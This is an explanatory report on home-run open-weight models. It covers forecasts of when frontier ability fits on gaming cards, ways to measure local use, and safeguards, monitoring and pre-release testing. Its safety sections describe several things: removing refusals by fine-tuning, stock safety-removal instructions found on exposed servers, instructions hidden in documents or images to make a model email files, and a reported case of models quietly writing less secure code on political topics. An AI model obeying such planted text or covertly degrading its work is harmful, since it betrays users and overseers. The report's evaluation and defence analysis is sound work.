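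DRAM prices are unlikely to fall before 2028. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that in mid-November, TrendForce expected prices to rise by 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two. Compounded, that is a rise of 8–31% over the year. A week later, the firm said that prices might be flat in the second half of 2027, and it expects them to fall in 2028.

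Memory supply could still be lower than expected. Industry sources cited in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expect shipments from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. The chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK hynix is one of the largest manufacturers, expects the shortage to last through 2030. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that output of the newest memory for graphics cards is limited because manufacturers favour server products.

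A forecast for the next two years should therefore not assume that home machines will have more memory. But people who already own a 32 GB card can download each better model that fits on it.

### Have hosted prices risen too?

Data centres need memory too, so the shortage could also have made hosted tokens more expensive. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that memory would take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending would rise by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. On these figures, for every $100 of capital spending in 2025, the companies would spend $105 on everything except memory in 2026 and $95 in 2027.

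Bogaart and colleagues report an estimate that the number of tokens the world's data centres can produce grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. They describe the comparison as difficult, but a gap that large would normally push prices up.

Not all providers' list prices had risen by late 2026. In November, Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.2 a fifth below its predecessor, and efficiency gains have probably offset some of the higher hardware costs. Providers can also ration capacity through tighter usage limits, which the price per token doesn't reflect. In the talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026), who founded a company that helps people run local models, predicts that providers will stop subsidising tokens and impose more limits. If so, running models locally would become more attractive, even with expensive graphics cards.

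The pressure may also ease. 凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports that some cloud companies began cutting their demand for server memory in the fourth quarter of 2026, although others quickly took up the available DRAM. TrendForce therefore lowered its forecast of 2027 memory sales, so its August estimate of 68% may prove too high.

### What else could slow the move to home machines

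The best open-weight models are getting larger. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, so models have to shrink further before the same ability fits on a gaming graphics card. Developers often release smaller models alongside the large ones, but they are not obliged to keep doing so.

Agents also need more computing time than chatbots. At 100 tokens a second, an RTX 5090 takes more than eight hours to finish a job of three million tokens. A hosted service can run several agents in parallel and finish sooner. In a commentary, Epoch AI argues that new, harder tasks don't stay expensive, because the price of any given capability falls quickly. A home user may therefore have to wait for a more efficient model even after the first capable one fits on the card.

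Stricter licences would slow companies more than individuals. Llama 2's licence, for instance, required businesses with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta, which made no difference to someone with a gaming PC. If Alibaba stopped publishing small models, the effect would be much larger.

Defences against distillation could lengthen the open-weight lag. The three US agencies recommend that American developers look for unusual prompts and new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommend sharing information about suspicious activity and subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, though an ordinary customer who is wrongly suspected could then get worse answers without knowing why. The companies that the agencies accuse already spread their requests across many services and use resellers to hide where the requests come from,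 so blocking one route may not achieve much.

### Testing a forecast and making another

Osman predicted in mid-2026 that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on a 32 GB RTX 5090 within about 18 months, and called the estimate conservative. By Osman's count, GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. If the parameter count halves every three and a half months, shrinking 744 billion to 27 billion takes 4.8 halvings, or about 17 months, which is close to Osman's forecast.

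On one measure, GLM-5.2's capability reached consumer hardware in only about two months. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, scored one point below GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. The 17-month calculation probably overstated how much shrinking was needed, because a mixture of experts is usually less capable than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. Going from GLM-5.2's 40 billion active parameters to 27 billion takes only 0.6 halvings, or two months, though the close match with what happened may be luck.

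The forecast has not clearly come true, though. Qwen3.8-27B needed a lot of reasoning to get its score. If the results of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* apply to these models, one with 27 billion parameters would also score about 21 percentage points lower on obscure facts than one with 744 billion. Osman didn't name a test, so people could reasonably disagree about whether local models have reached this level.

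A more useful forecast specifies the score. The table estimates when a model that fits in 32 GB will score 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, matching Claude Fable 5.2, which was released in November 2026. It assumes that the first open-weight model to reach that score will be about the size of Kimi K3.

| | Fast | Central | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date at the frontier | November 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 |
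| Open-weight lag | 4 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| Time to shrink | 2 months | 7 months | 23 months |
| Date on a 32 GB card | May 2027 | December 2027 | August 2029 |

Epoch estimates a lag of four months under its looser definition of catching up and six months under its stricter one. The ten-month lag is the upper estimate from private benchmarks. The fast column assumes that shrinking takes as long as it did for GLM-5.2. The central and slow columns apply the density trend to Kimi K3, using its 104 billion active parameters in the central column and all 2.8 trillion parameters in the slow one.

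The index scores give a rough check on the central estimate. Qwen3.8-27B scored about 153 in August 2026, 21 points below the target of 174. If the best local models improve by 14 to 22 points a year, as the best closed models have recently, they will reach the target between July 2027 and February 2028, a period that includes the central estimate. The slow column assumes long delays at both steps, but recent local models have caught up much faster than that. **A reasonable range is May 2027 to the end of 2028**, with late 2027 most likely.

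Index scores should show before December 2027 whether this forecast is off. If progress towards that date is steady, the best model for a 32 GB card would score about 166 points in June 2027 on the same version of the index. A score below 160 would mean that the central date is too early, and a score above 170 would mean that it is too late. If no open-weight model of any size has reached 174 by September 2027, the delay is in open-weight models catching up with closed ones. If a large open-weight model has reached 174 but small models remain far behind, the delay is in fitting the same capability into a smaller model.

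## Finding out where local models run and monitoring their use

A regulator may know when a capability will fit on a gaming card without knowing how many people will run it there. Nobody can count those people directly, because a laptop running a model offline sends no network traffic. Researchers count downloads and servers exposed to the internet, among other things, and have to guess how these relate to the number of users.

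### What an outsider can count

Download figures are the easiest to get. In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that Chinese models had made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But downloads don't measure how many people use a model. An office can download a model once and copy it to 100 laptops, while an automated testing system may fetch the same file every night and add 30 downloads a month without anyone asking the model a question. The repository's operator also can't tell where a file ends up. A full 1,490 GB download of Kimi K3 won't be for a gaming PC, but a 17 GB copy of Qwen3.8-27B could be for a home computer or a data centre.

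The makers of local software are better placed to count users. The usage data that Ollama may collect would let it estimate how many copies people actually use. Its count would still leave out computers that stay offline and people who use other programs, such as llama.cpp, and outsiders could not check it.

Internet scans don't depend on a company's cooperation. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting can let anyone on the internet use the model. *Silent Brothers*, published in early 2026, describes a search for computers exposed this way by SentinelLABS security researchers and Censys, a company that maps the internet. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once. About 23,000 stayed reachable and accounted for roughly three-quarters of all observations.

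Many of these computers were not in homes. One classification put 56% on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. A second put 32% on telecom or residential networks and 32% with the largest cloud companies. These shares suggest that between 56,000 and 98,000 of the computers might be in homes, though some of those would be in offices. The researchers could not identify the network type for nearly a fifth of the computers.

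Most of the models were a suitable size for home hardware. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, and 72% of the quantised formats that SentinelLABS recorded used four bits. A 14-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits takes up about 8 GB, which fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

The scan misses everyone who left Ollama's setting unchanged or uses a different program. The number of exposed servers is also uncertain. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) cites an estimate by the security firm Cyera of roughly 300,000 in May 2026. SentinelLABS's total is lower, even though it counted every computer it saw over nearly ten months, which should produce a higher number than a count at one moment. Exposure may have grown in between, or the two groups may have counted differently.

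A survey can reach people who run models on offline laptops, because it doesn't depend on detecting the machine. But it would need to be large. If 2% of adults ran local models, a random survey of 1,000 people would include about 20 of them, giving an estimate of roughly 1% to 3%. Some people would also answer wrongly by mistake, since Ollama offers both local and cloud models in the same program, and anyone using a model for fraud would have a good reason to lie.

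Precise figures exist for requests sent to hosting companies, but they exclude local use. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter, a hosted service, in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. In October, the three most used models on the service were all Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A rise in the open-weight share might even mean that people are renting these models instead of running them at home.

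A regulator can therefore be fairly confident that tens of thousands of people run models on home machines, because that many have left their machines accessible from the internet. The true number could be many times higher, and none of these methods gives an upper limit.

### The House committees' investigation

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which reported the download figure, investigated how far Chinese open-weight models had spread through American business. The investigation began in April 2026 and took seven months. The committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and met privately with federal agencies, industry and academics. The House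 Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release, adds that they looked into the models' training data, possible distillation and how companies acquire the models.

According to one analysis, American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. Anyone can download the weights without signing a contract or paying the developer, so there is often no commercial record. A company can then adapt the model, rename it and put it in a product without telling anyone where it came from.

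Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's main in-house model, on a base model from Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash told the committees that it had approved 25 families of Chinese models and deployed them in a "non-trivial" way.

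DoorDash counted a model as "non-trivial" only if running it had cost at least $5,000, so its count leaves out small uses. A computer with an RTX 5090 that drew 500 watts all year would use about $660 of electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. If an engineer at a company with the same rule ran a model on a desktop they already had, the model would probably not be counted, however sensitive the work.

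The evidence that Chinese models are widely used is weaker than the evidence that their use is hard to track. The committees chose three companies as illustrations, and the download and OpenRouter figures don't show how many firms depend on these models. The report also comes from two Republican chairmen who want the government to support American alternatives. It contains even less evidence about home use. Airbnb's models run on an American service provider's servers, and Moonshot AI's recent base models are far too large for a gaming card. But the committees' explanation of why use is hard to track also applies to home users, who can download a model without leaving a commercial record. Uren notes the committees' warning that data from services like OpenRouter could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, since people can run them privately.

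One group of the committees' recommendations has the heading "Know What Is Running". Three of the report's 12 recommendations would most directly serve that aim. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes them as a standard for where models come from, an AI bill of materials and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. A bill of materials lists a product's components. For Composer 2, it would name Moonshot AI's base model and might also describe Anysphere's further training. A customer could then check whether a newly discovered flaw in the base model affected Cursor.

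Such a list depends on the company keeping accurate records and reporting them honestly. If Anysphere had left the base model off the list, customers would still have needed an outsider to recognise it. The same limitation applies to a rule the Trump administration was considering in November, which would make American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. Neither measure would affect someone who downloads a model for personal use, since that person has no customers to inform or company accounts to inspect.

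### When an organisation runs its own model

An organisation that runs a local model has to do some of the work that a hosting company would otherwise do. Suppose a law firm buys a workstation with an RTX 5090, installs Ollama and lets 30 employees use Qwen3.8-27B.

The firm needs an inventory of which machines run a model, who is responsible for each, and which files and programs the model can reach. The inventory is out of date as soon as an employee installs LM Studio on a work laptop, and the firm gets no invoice that would reveal the installation. Software that manages the firm's laptops can search for such programs or for very large files. It can't search an employee's own computer at home, so the firm may never find out about a model there.

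For each model, the firm should record where the file came from, its version and its hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so if the firm's hash doesn't match the publisher's, the files differ. A matching hash doesn't prove who trained the model, because someone can fine-tune a model, rename it and publish a hash for the result. So the firm should also keep a fixed set of test questions and ask them again whenever it installs a new file. These tests can still miss problems that ordinary legal questions don't trigger. According to Bot Mutiny, for example, the committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

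The firm could do itself the most damage through poor access control. To let 30 people share the workstation, someone has to change the Ollama setting that keeps other computers out. If the office firewall doesn't block outside connections, strangers can then use the model while the firm pays for the electricity. They may also be able to run code or use other programs through the model, as nearly half of the computers in the SentinelLABS scan advertised models that could call tools in this way. An intruder might ask the model which passwords appear in the firm's documents. The firm can check whether the model is exposed by trying to connect from outside the office. Graphics card activity at three in the morning is also a warning sign.

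A safer arrangement puts a gateway in front of the model, a program that makes employees log in before it passes on their requests. The gateway can also log who asked for what, which model version answered and which tools it used. The logs will miss any requests that someone with an account on the workstation sends straight to Ollama. The firm can look for gaps by comparing the logs with the card's activity. If the model writes 100 tokens a second for one user at a time, 720,000 logged tokens account for two hours of writing. If the card was busy for five hours, reading long prompts might explain some of the difference, but somebody should check for unlogged requests.

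Keeping a complete record of prompts also brings back part of the problem the firm was trying to avoid, because it puts every client's confidential papers in one place, where a thief or an opposing lawyer may try to obtain them. The firm could delete the text after a few days and keep only times, names and model versions for longer. It would then know who had used the model and when, but not what they had asked, which may be too little to investigate a complaint.

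Filters can check the text going into and out of the model, for example to stop it from sending a client's name to a search engine. They let some harmful requests through and block some harmless ones. They may also miss instructions hidden in a document, such as tiny white text in a contract that tells the model to email the file elsewhere. SentinelLABS warns that attackers can also hide instructions in images, which 22% of the computers in its scan could process. A firm can test its filter by sending it 50 known bad requests every month and counting how many get through. It can learn about harmless requests that were blocked from complaints. If a filter that normally stops ten requests a week suddenly stops none, someone may have switched it off.

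The firm also has to update the software that runs the model. In 2026, Ollama had a flaw that let anyone who could reach a server read parts of its memory, including other users' conversations and passwords for other services, with three requests. The developers released a fix on 25 February, but Cyera did not disclose the flaw until 5 May, so a firm that waited for the public warning would have gone without the fix for 69 days. Automatic updates can also be unsafe. NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn off Ollama's automatic updater because it had unpatched security flaws. The firm can find machines that need updating by comparing each one's version number with the latest release. This check doesn't show whether anyone has already used the flaw, and reading a server's memory may leave only three odd entries in a log.

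Updating the model is a separate decision. Known weaknesses stay in the firm's model file until someone replaces it. The firm should run its test questions on the new model before switching and keep the old file in case it has to switch back.

When something goes wrong, an employee must be able to disconnect the workstation, save the logs, change any exposed passwords and tell the affected clients. The usual weakness is that nobody has decided who does this. An outsider who notices an exposed machine may also be unable to find its owner. Switching off a model can disrupt other work. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, although it could replace most others almost immediately. A firm can test how much it depends on a model by rehearsing a day without it.

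Two hours of this work a week at $60 an hour costs $6,240 a year, so a small firm that bought the workstation to save money may be tempted to skip the work.

### Safeguards on a private computer

The law firm can enforce its rules because it owns the workstation and employs the people who use it. People at home own their computers and don't have to answer to anyone for how they set them up. Sokhansanj proposes three kinds of technical safeguard for local AI: tracking where content came from, computing environments with adjustable safety settings, and oversight shared by open-source developers and users. Sokhansanj offers these as a starting point for rethinking governance, not as a complete system.

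Content tracking would help other people recognise what a model has produced. A statistical watermark is one way to do this for text. Before each token, the software uses a secret rule to split the possible tokens in half and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one half. Ordinary text would have about 100 of every 200 tokens from the favoured half. If a text has 140, the difference is more than five times the usual random variation, so someone who knows the rule can be almost certain that the software wrote it.

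The software adds this kind of watermark when it picks the next token, and a local user controls that step. They can install software that doesn't add the watermark, or have another model rephrase the text. A watermark can therefore identify AI-generated text only from users who are willing to leave it in, such as a newspaper that labels its AI-generated summaries. The absence of a watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

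Adjustable safe environments could keep a model away from private files, cut off its internet access or screen its answers. They can restrict a child using a parent's computer, or an employee with a managed laptop, because someone else has the administrator's password. The owner can turn them off, but many owners would want them even without being required to use them, since an agent that can delete files may delete the wrong ones.

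Shared oversight is best at finding problems in things that are already public. Volunteers can examine popular model files, report security flaws and warn others about suspicious downloads. An independent developer discovered Composer 2's origin, and SentinelLABS found at least 201 exposed servers using standard instructions designed to remove a model's safety limits. These methods can't show what a person types into an offline laptop, and Sokhansanj accepts that nobody can monitor local AI from outside without hacking into the machine.

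Sokhansanj also proposes dividing rule-making among several institutions, involving communities in it, and creating safe harbours, which protect people from some legal liability if they behave responsibly. This protection gives developers and businesses a reason to adopt safeguards that nobody can force on them, but it offers little to an anonymous fraudster who doesn't expect to be sued.

So these proposals can't stop someone who controls the machine and wants to get round them. They could still have a large effect on everyone else, because most people seem to use what the popular tools offer them. Nearly half of the computers in the SentinelLABS scan had a model in the same quantised format, and Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common model families by every count the researchers used. If a few developers built safeguards into their standard downloads, many users would get them by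 default. But ways of removing safeguards also spread as standard downloads, as the 201 servers show.

### The privacy case against monitoring people's own computers

A government could try to go further by requiring every computer to monitor its owner's requests to local models and report suspicious ones. Even a very accurate monitor would mostly report innocent people. Suppose ten million people run local models and 100 of them are planning serious harm. A monitor that catches 99% of those 100 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would report 99 real cases and about 10,000 innocent people. This assumes the 100 leave the monitor running, but they have the strongest reason to remove it. If they removed it, the monitor would mostly cover people who plan no harm, including therapists and lawyers who had moved to a local model to keep their clients' information confidential.

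*What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* (Stanley, 2025) argues more broadly for leaving local use private. Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), points out that people may want a model to search their emails, photos and private writing, or to answer a question they don't want anyone to know they asked. With a hosted model, they have to trust the company's promises about what it does with their data. Stanley also sees a threat to privacy in a security organisation's proposal that AI companies and the US government share information about suspicious user behaviour. Stanley expects the spread of local models to help determine whether language models become a centralised and perhaps authoritarian technology or a more democratic one.

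Stanley is writing about hosted services, but the objection is even stronger for monitoring on personal devices, which people had turned to in order to avoid surveillance. Sokhansanj makes a related point about political activists, who can use a local model to plan a campaign without a company or a government recording every prompt. A monitor that reports suspicious requests would put that privacy at risk in any country whose government regards its opponents as suspicious.

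The privacy argument doesn't rule out every kind of monitoring. Scanning the internet for exposed servers is much less intrusive, because those servers already respond to anyone who connects, though researchers should still collect only the data they need. It is also harder to object to a hosting company looking for fraud among its own customers, since that kind of monitoring has led to account bans. The argument shows that monitoring everyone's computer would be a bad way to measure the harm people do with local models, but it doesn't show how much harm there is.

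Fewer people may run local models than the technology would allow. Stanley compares local models to email. Anyone can run their own email server, but nearly everyone uses Gmail or another large service because it is easier. The few who run their own have what Stanley calls an "escape valve". If the same happens with language models, most people will stay with providers that can monitor them. Those who leave will include people with confidential work and people whom a provider has banned. Their computers look the same from the outside, so the police will usually learn about the banned users from a victim or a seized laptop.

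## Testing a model before its weights are released

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall them or force a fix onto the copies, so its last chance to keep a dangerous model out of circulation is before release. The tests therefore have to anticipate what skilled people might do with the model years later, with tools that don't exist yet.

Releasing a model's weights too early is usually a worse mistake than waiting. If a developer delays release by two months to test the model and finds no problems, both the developer and users have lost two months.

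### From a list of harms to a decision

A developer first has to decide which harms would be serious enough to stop a release, and what level of ability would make a model too dangerous to release. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It rates a model "High" in biology if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The developer should set such thresholds before seeing any results, because a company that has spent millions on a model has a motive to find that it falls just below them.

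Testing the model as released shows how it will behave for ordinary users, including which requests it will refuse. It shows little about what a determined attacker could do, because anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo the refusal training. The developer therefore also has to test a version that its own staff have modified, using about as much skill, data and money as a capable attacker might have.

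The next step is to compare the results with what people can already do using existing models and other tools. The extra harm that a release makes possible is its marginal risk, while absolute risk is the total harm possible with the model, whatever else is available. A model can have a high absolute risk and a low marginal risk if an equally dangerous model is already on thousands of computers.

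The developer then publishes the weights, keeps them private or opens access in stages. It might start with a small group of testers, then offer the model as a hosted service, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published its weights afterwards, according to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A hosted stage lets the developer observe misuse while it can still switch the model off, but someone planning serious harm may wait until the weights are published.

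Casper and colleagues also discuss options between releasing all of a model's weights and withholding them. A developer could publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own server, but the user's computer would have to contact the server for every token, and attackers might reconstruct the missing layers. Another option is to run the model in encrypted form, but this currently works only up to tens of millions of parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of the models people run at home.

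### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI went through most of these steps before it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. The smaller model has 20.9 billion parameters and runs on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the role of an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training system to fine-tune gpt-oss-120b. They left out self-improvement because they thought the model was far from the danger level and that more fine-tuning would hardly change that.

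The researchers first made a version of the model that refused almost no requests. For biology, they trained it further on specialist material and on using a web browser. The model did worst in early tests at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they added practice at that. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

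| Test | Expert score | Result for fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of making a biological threat | about 20% | Above the experts |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below the experts, one point above OpenAI's o3 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3 |
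| Professional hacking puzzles | not measured | Three points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | not measured | None completed unaided |

OpenAI had already judged o3, a hosted model from April 2025, to be below its High level. SecureBio, an outside non-profit, ran four more biology tests. The fine-tuned model scored about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

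The cybersecurity training barely helped. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network, but not a well-resourced attacker searching published code for flaws. Running the model locally makes that kind of search easier because nobody else sees the failed attempts.

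OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area. The company also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. OpenAI released the full weights of both gpt-oss models.

### Objections to the tests

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check its method while it could still change it, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. One reviewer, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, judged that OpenAI had carried out five of METR's six most urgent recommendations. OpenAI only partly met the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. An outsider can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3, but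 not how far either model was from the threshold for a High rating. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. METR says this did not alter its conclusions.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models they compared it with. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, so it doesn't weaken the case for release. A more serious worry is that the tests may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because the training sets were fairly small and the agents had only basic tools. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that someone might gain more by training the model on the kind of documents OpenAI had filtered out.

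OpenAI ran the worst-case tests only on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. This was a reasonable way to estimate the most either model could do, since gpt-oss-20b is weaker on most benchmarks. Without a browser, gpt-oss-20b answered 6.7% of one set of factual questions correctly, compared with 16.8% for gpt-oss-120b. But a smaller model can also give unsafe answers more often, so developers should test every size for this, as OpenAI did. In difficult conversations about violent crime, gpt-oss-20b avoided unsafe answers 74% of the time, compared with 82% for gpt-oss-120b.

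The marginal-risk comparison is less informative about home use. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the strongest open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, which need data-centre servers. That comparison suits an attacker who can rent such servers unnoticed. For someone who wants to avoid any hosting company, gpt-oss-20b should be compared with the models that already ran on a 16 GB machine, since a release can greatly improve what people can run at home without improving what is available in data centres.

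The reassurance also goes out of date quickly. By February 2026, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B roughly matched o3 in general ability and fit on a gaming graphics card, though it may have less biology knowledge. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

### GLM-5.2, which the US government tested after release

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Governments can also test a model after release, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a very large model. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on rented data-centre hardware. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days after the weights appeared.

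CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% of the available points. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%, both tested without their external filters.

The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building attacks without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. Z.ai had published no results of its own on cyberattacks or safeguards.

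CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. This probably matters little for the attack-building tasks, which GLM-5.2 was already attempting, though extra training could still have improved its skill. It matters more in biology, where CAISI measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. The results therefore don't show how much the model would help someone build a weapon.

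| | gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | GLM-5.2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested it | Developer, with outside reviewers | US government |
| When | Before release | After release |
| Refusals removed | Yes | No |
| Further training in dangerous skills | Yes | No |
| Could stop the release | Yes | No |

Hosting companies can still use a test done after release to decide which customers to watch, and software makers can use it to decide how quickly to fix flaws in their products. CAISI also has no commercial interest in a good result, unlike a developer testing its own model. Two weeks later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published another check of a Chinese model, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

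Governments could test models earlier if developers let them. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. The framework therefore leaves out GLM and Kimi. NIST is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift, or how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Uplift is more useful than a benchmark score for deciding whether to release a model.

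### When small steps add up

Developers that consider only marginal risk can approve every release while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose a model that scores 100 on some test can give a novice serious help with a weapon, and the best downloadable model scores 60. Developers agree to publish only models that score at most five points more than the best one available. If each release scores five points more than the last, people can download a model that scores 100 after eight releases, all of which followed the rule.

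Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. In the example, a ceiling of 80 would stop the fifth release, however little risk it added. OpenAI used both kinds of test for gpt-oss, checking whether the model reached High and whether it went far beyond rival models. Developers could also compare each model with the best one available on a fixed date, so that the comparison includes the total increase since then.

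There is still good reason to keep the marginal test. If people already have a model that scores 95 on their computers, withholding another 95-point model protects almost nobody and deprives users of whatever the new one does better. A ceiling also restrains only the developers who accept it. A cautious company can refuse to release models that score above 80, but once another developer publishes an 85-point model, that refusal no longer keeps that level of ability out of circulation.

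The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss fell while OpenAI was still testing it, although the model hadn't changed. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but before it finished, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out and roughly matched the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. Neither rival came with published worst-case tests, yet their release made it easier to justify releasing gpt-oss, which OpenAI had tested carefully.

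A finding that a model adds little risk beyond what already exists gives one company a reason to release it at that time, but doesn't show that the whole series of releases is safe. Someone other than the company making the next release needs to track the total risk added.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If users can remove refusals, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. At 4.5 bits per weight, such a model takes up about 4 GB, which is a size that people run at home.

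Their filter first searched every training document for terms associated with dangerous biology, and more than 90% of documents passed. A small language model then screened the flagged documents to determine which to remove. The strictest version skipped this second step and removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total. Running both steps took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

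The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons, and about as well on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 fine-tuning steps (updates to the weights) on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted this training, more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences had. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't teach them the material either, but it quickly undid circuit-breaking, a competing method that disrupts how a trained model processes dangerous topics.

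The filtered models could still use information they were given, and they answered well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit-breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. This is a serious limit because a home user can connect a local model to a search engine or a folder of papers. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model much. That argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a long procedure in which the model has to combine many papers and spot mistakes.

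Ten thousand steps is also a small amount of fine-tuning. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre cards, and a few thousand more steps would have cost little. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main obstacle would be finding good training material, which might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Casper and colleagues, who include some of the same authors, later wrote that it is unclear whether this is much of a barrier.

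The evidence from gpt-oss is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several sets of biology data, but gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that cut. The two results are compatible, since halving the data leaves plenty to learn from, while *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly everything on the topic. Developers rarely publish how much they filter, so it is hard to tell which result a new model will resemble.

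Filtering also works better against some harms than others. Building a pathogen requires precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. Writing abuse requires no such knowledge, and filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models less willing to produce it. Hacking may be the hardest case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* tested small, lightly trained models with multiple-choice questions about harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, so its results may not hold for a current 27-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering.

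### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to modify for harmful uses while keeping it useful and easy to adapt for other purposes. In one common approach, they repeatedly simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights so that such fine-tuning achieves less.

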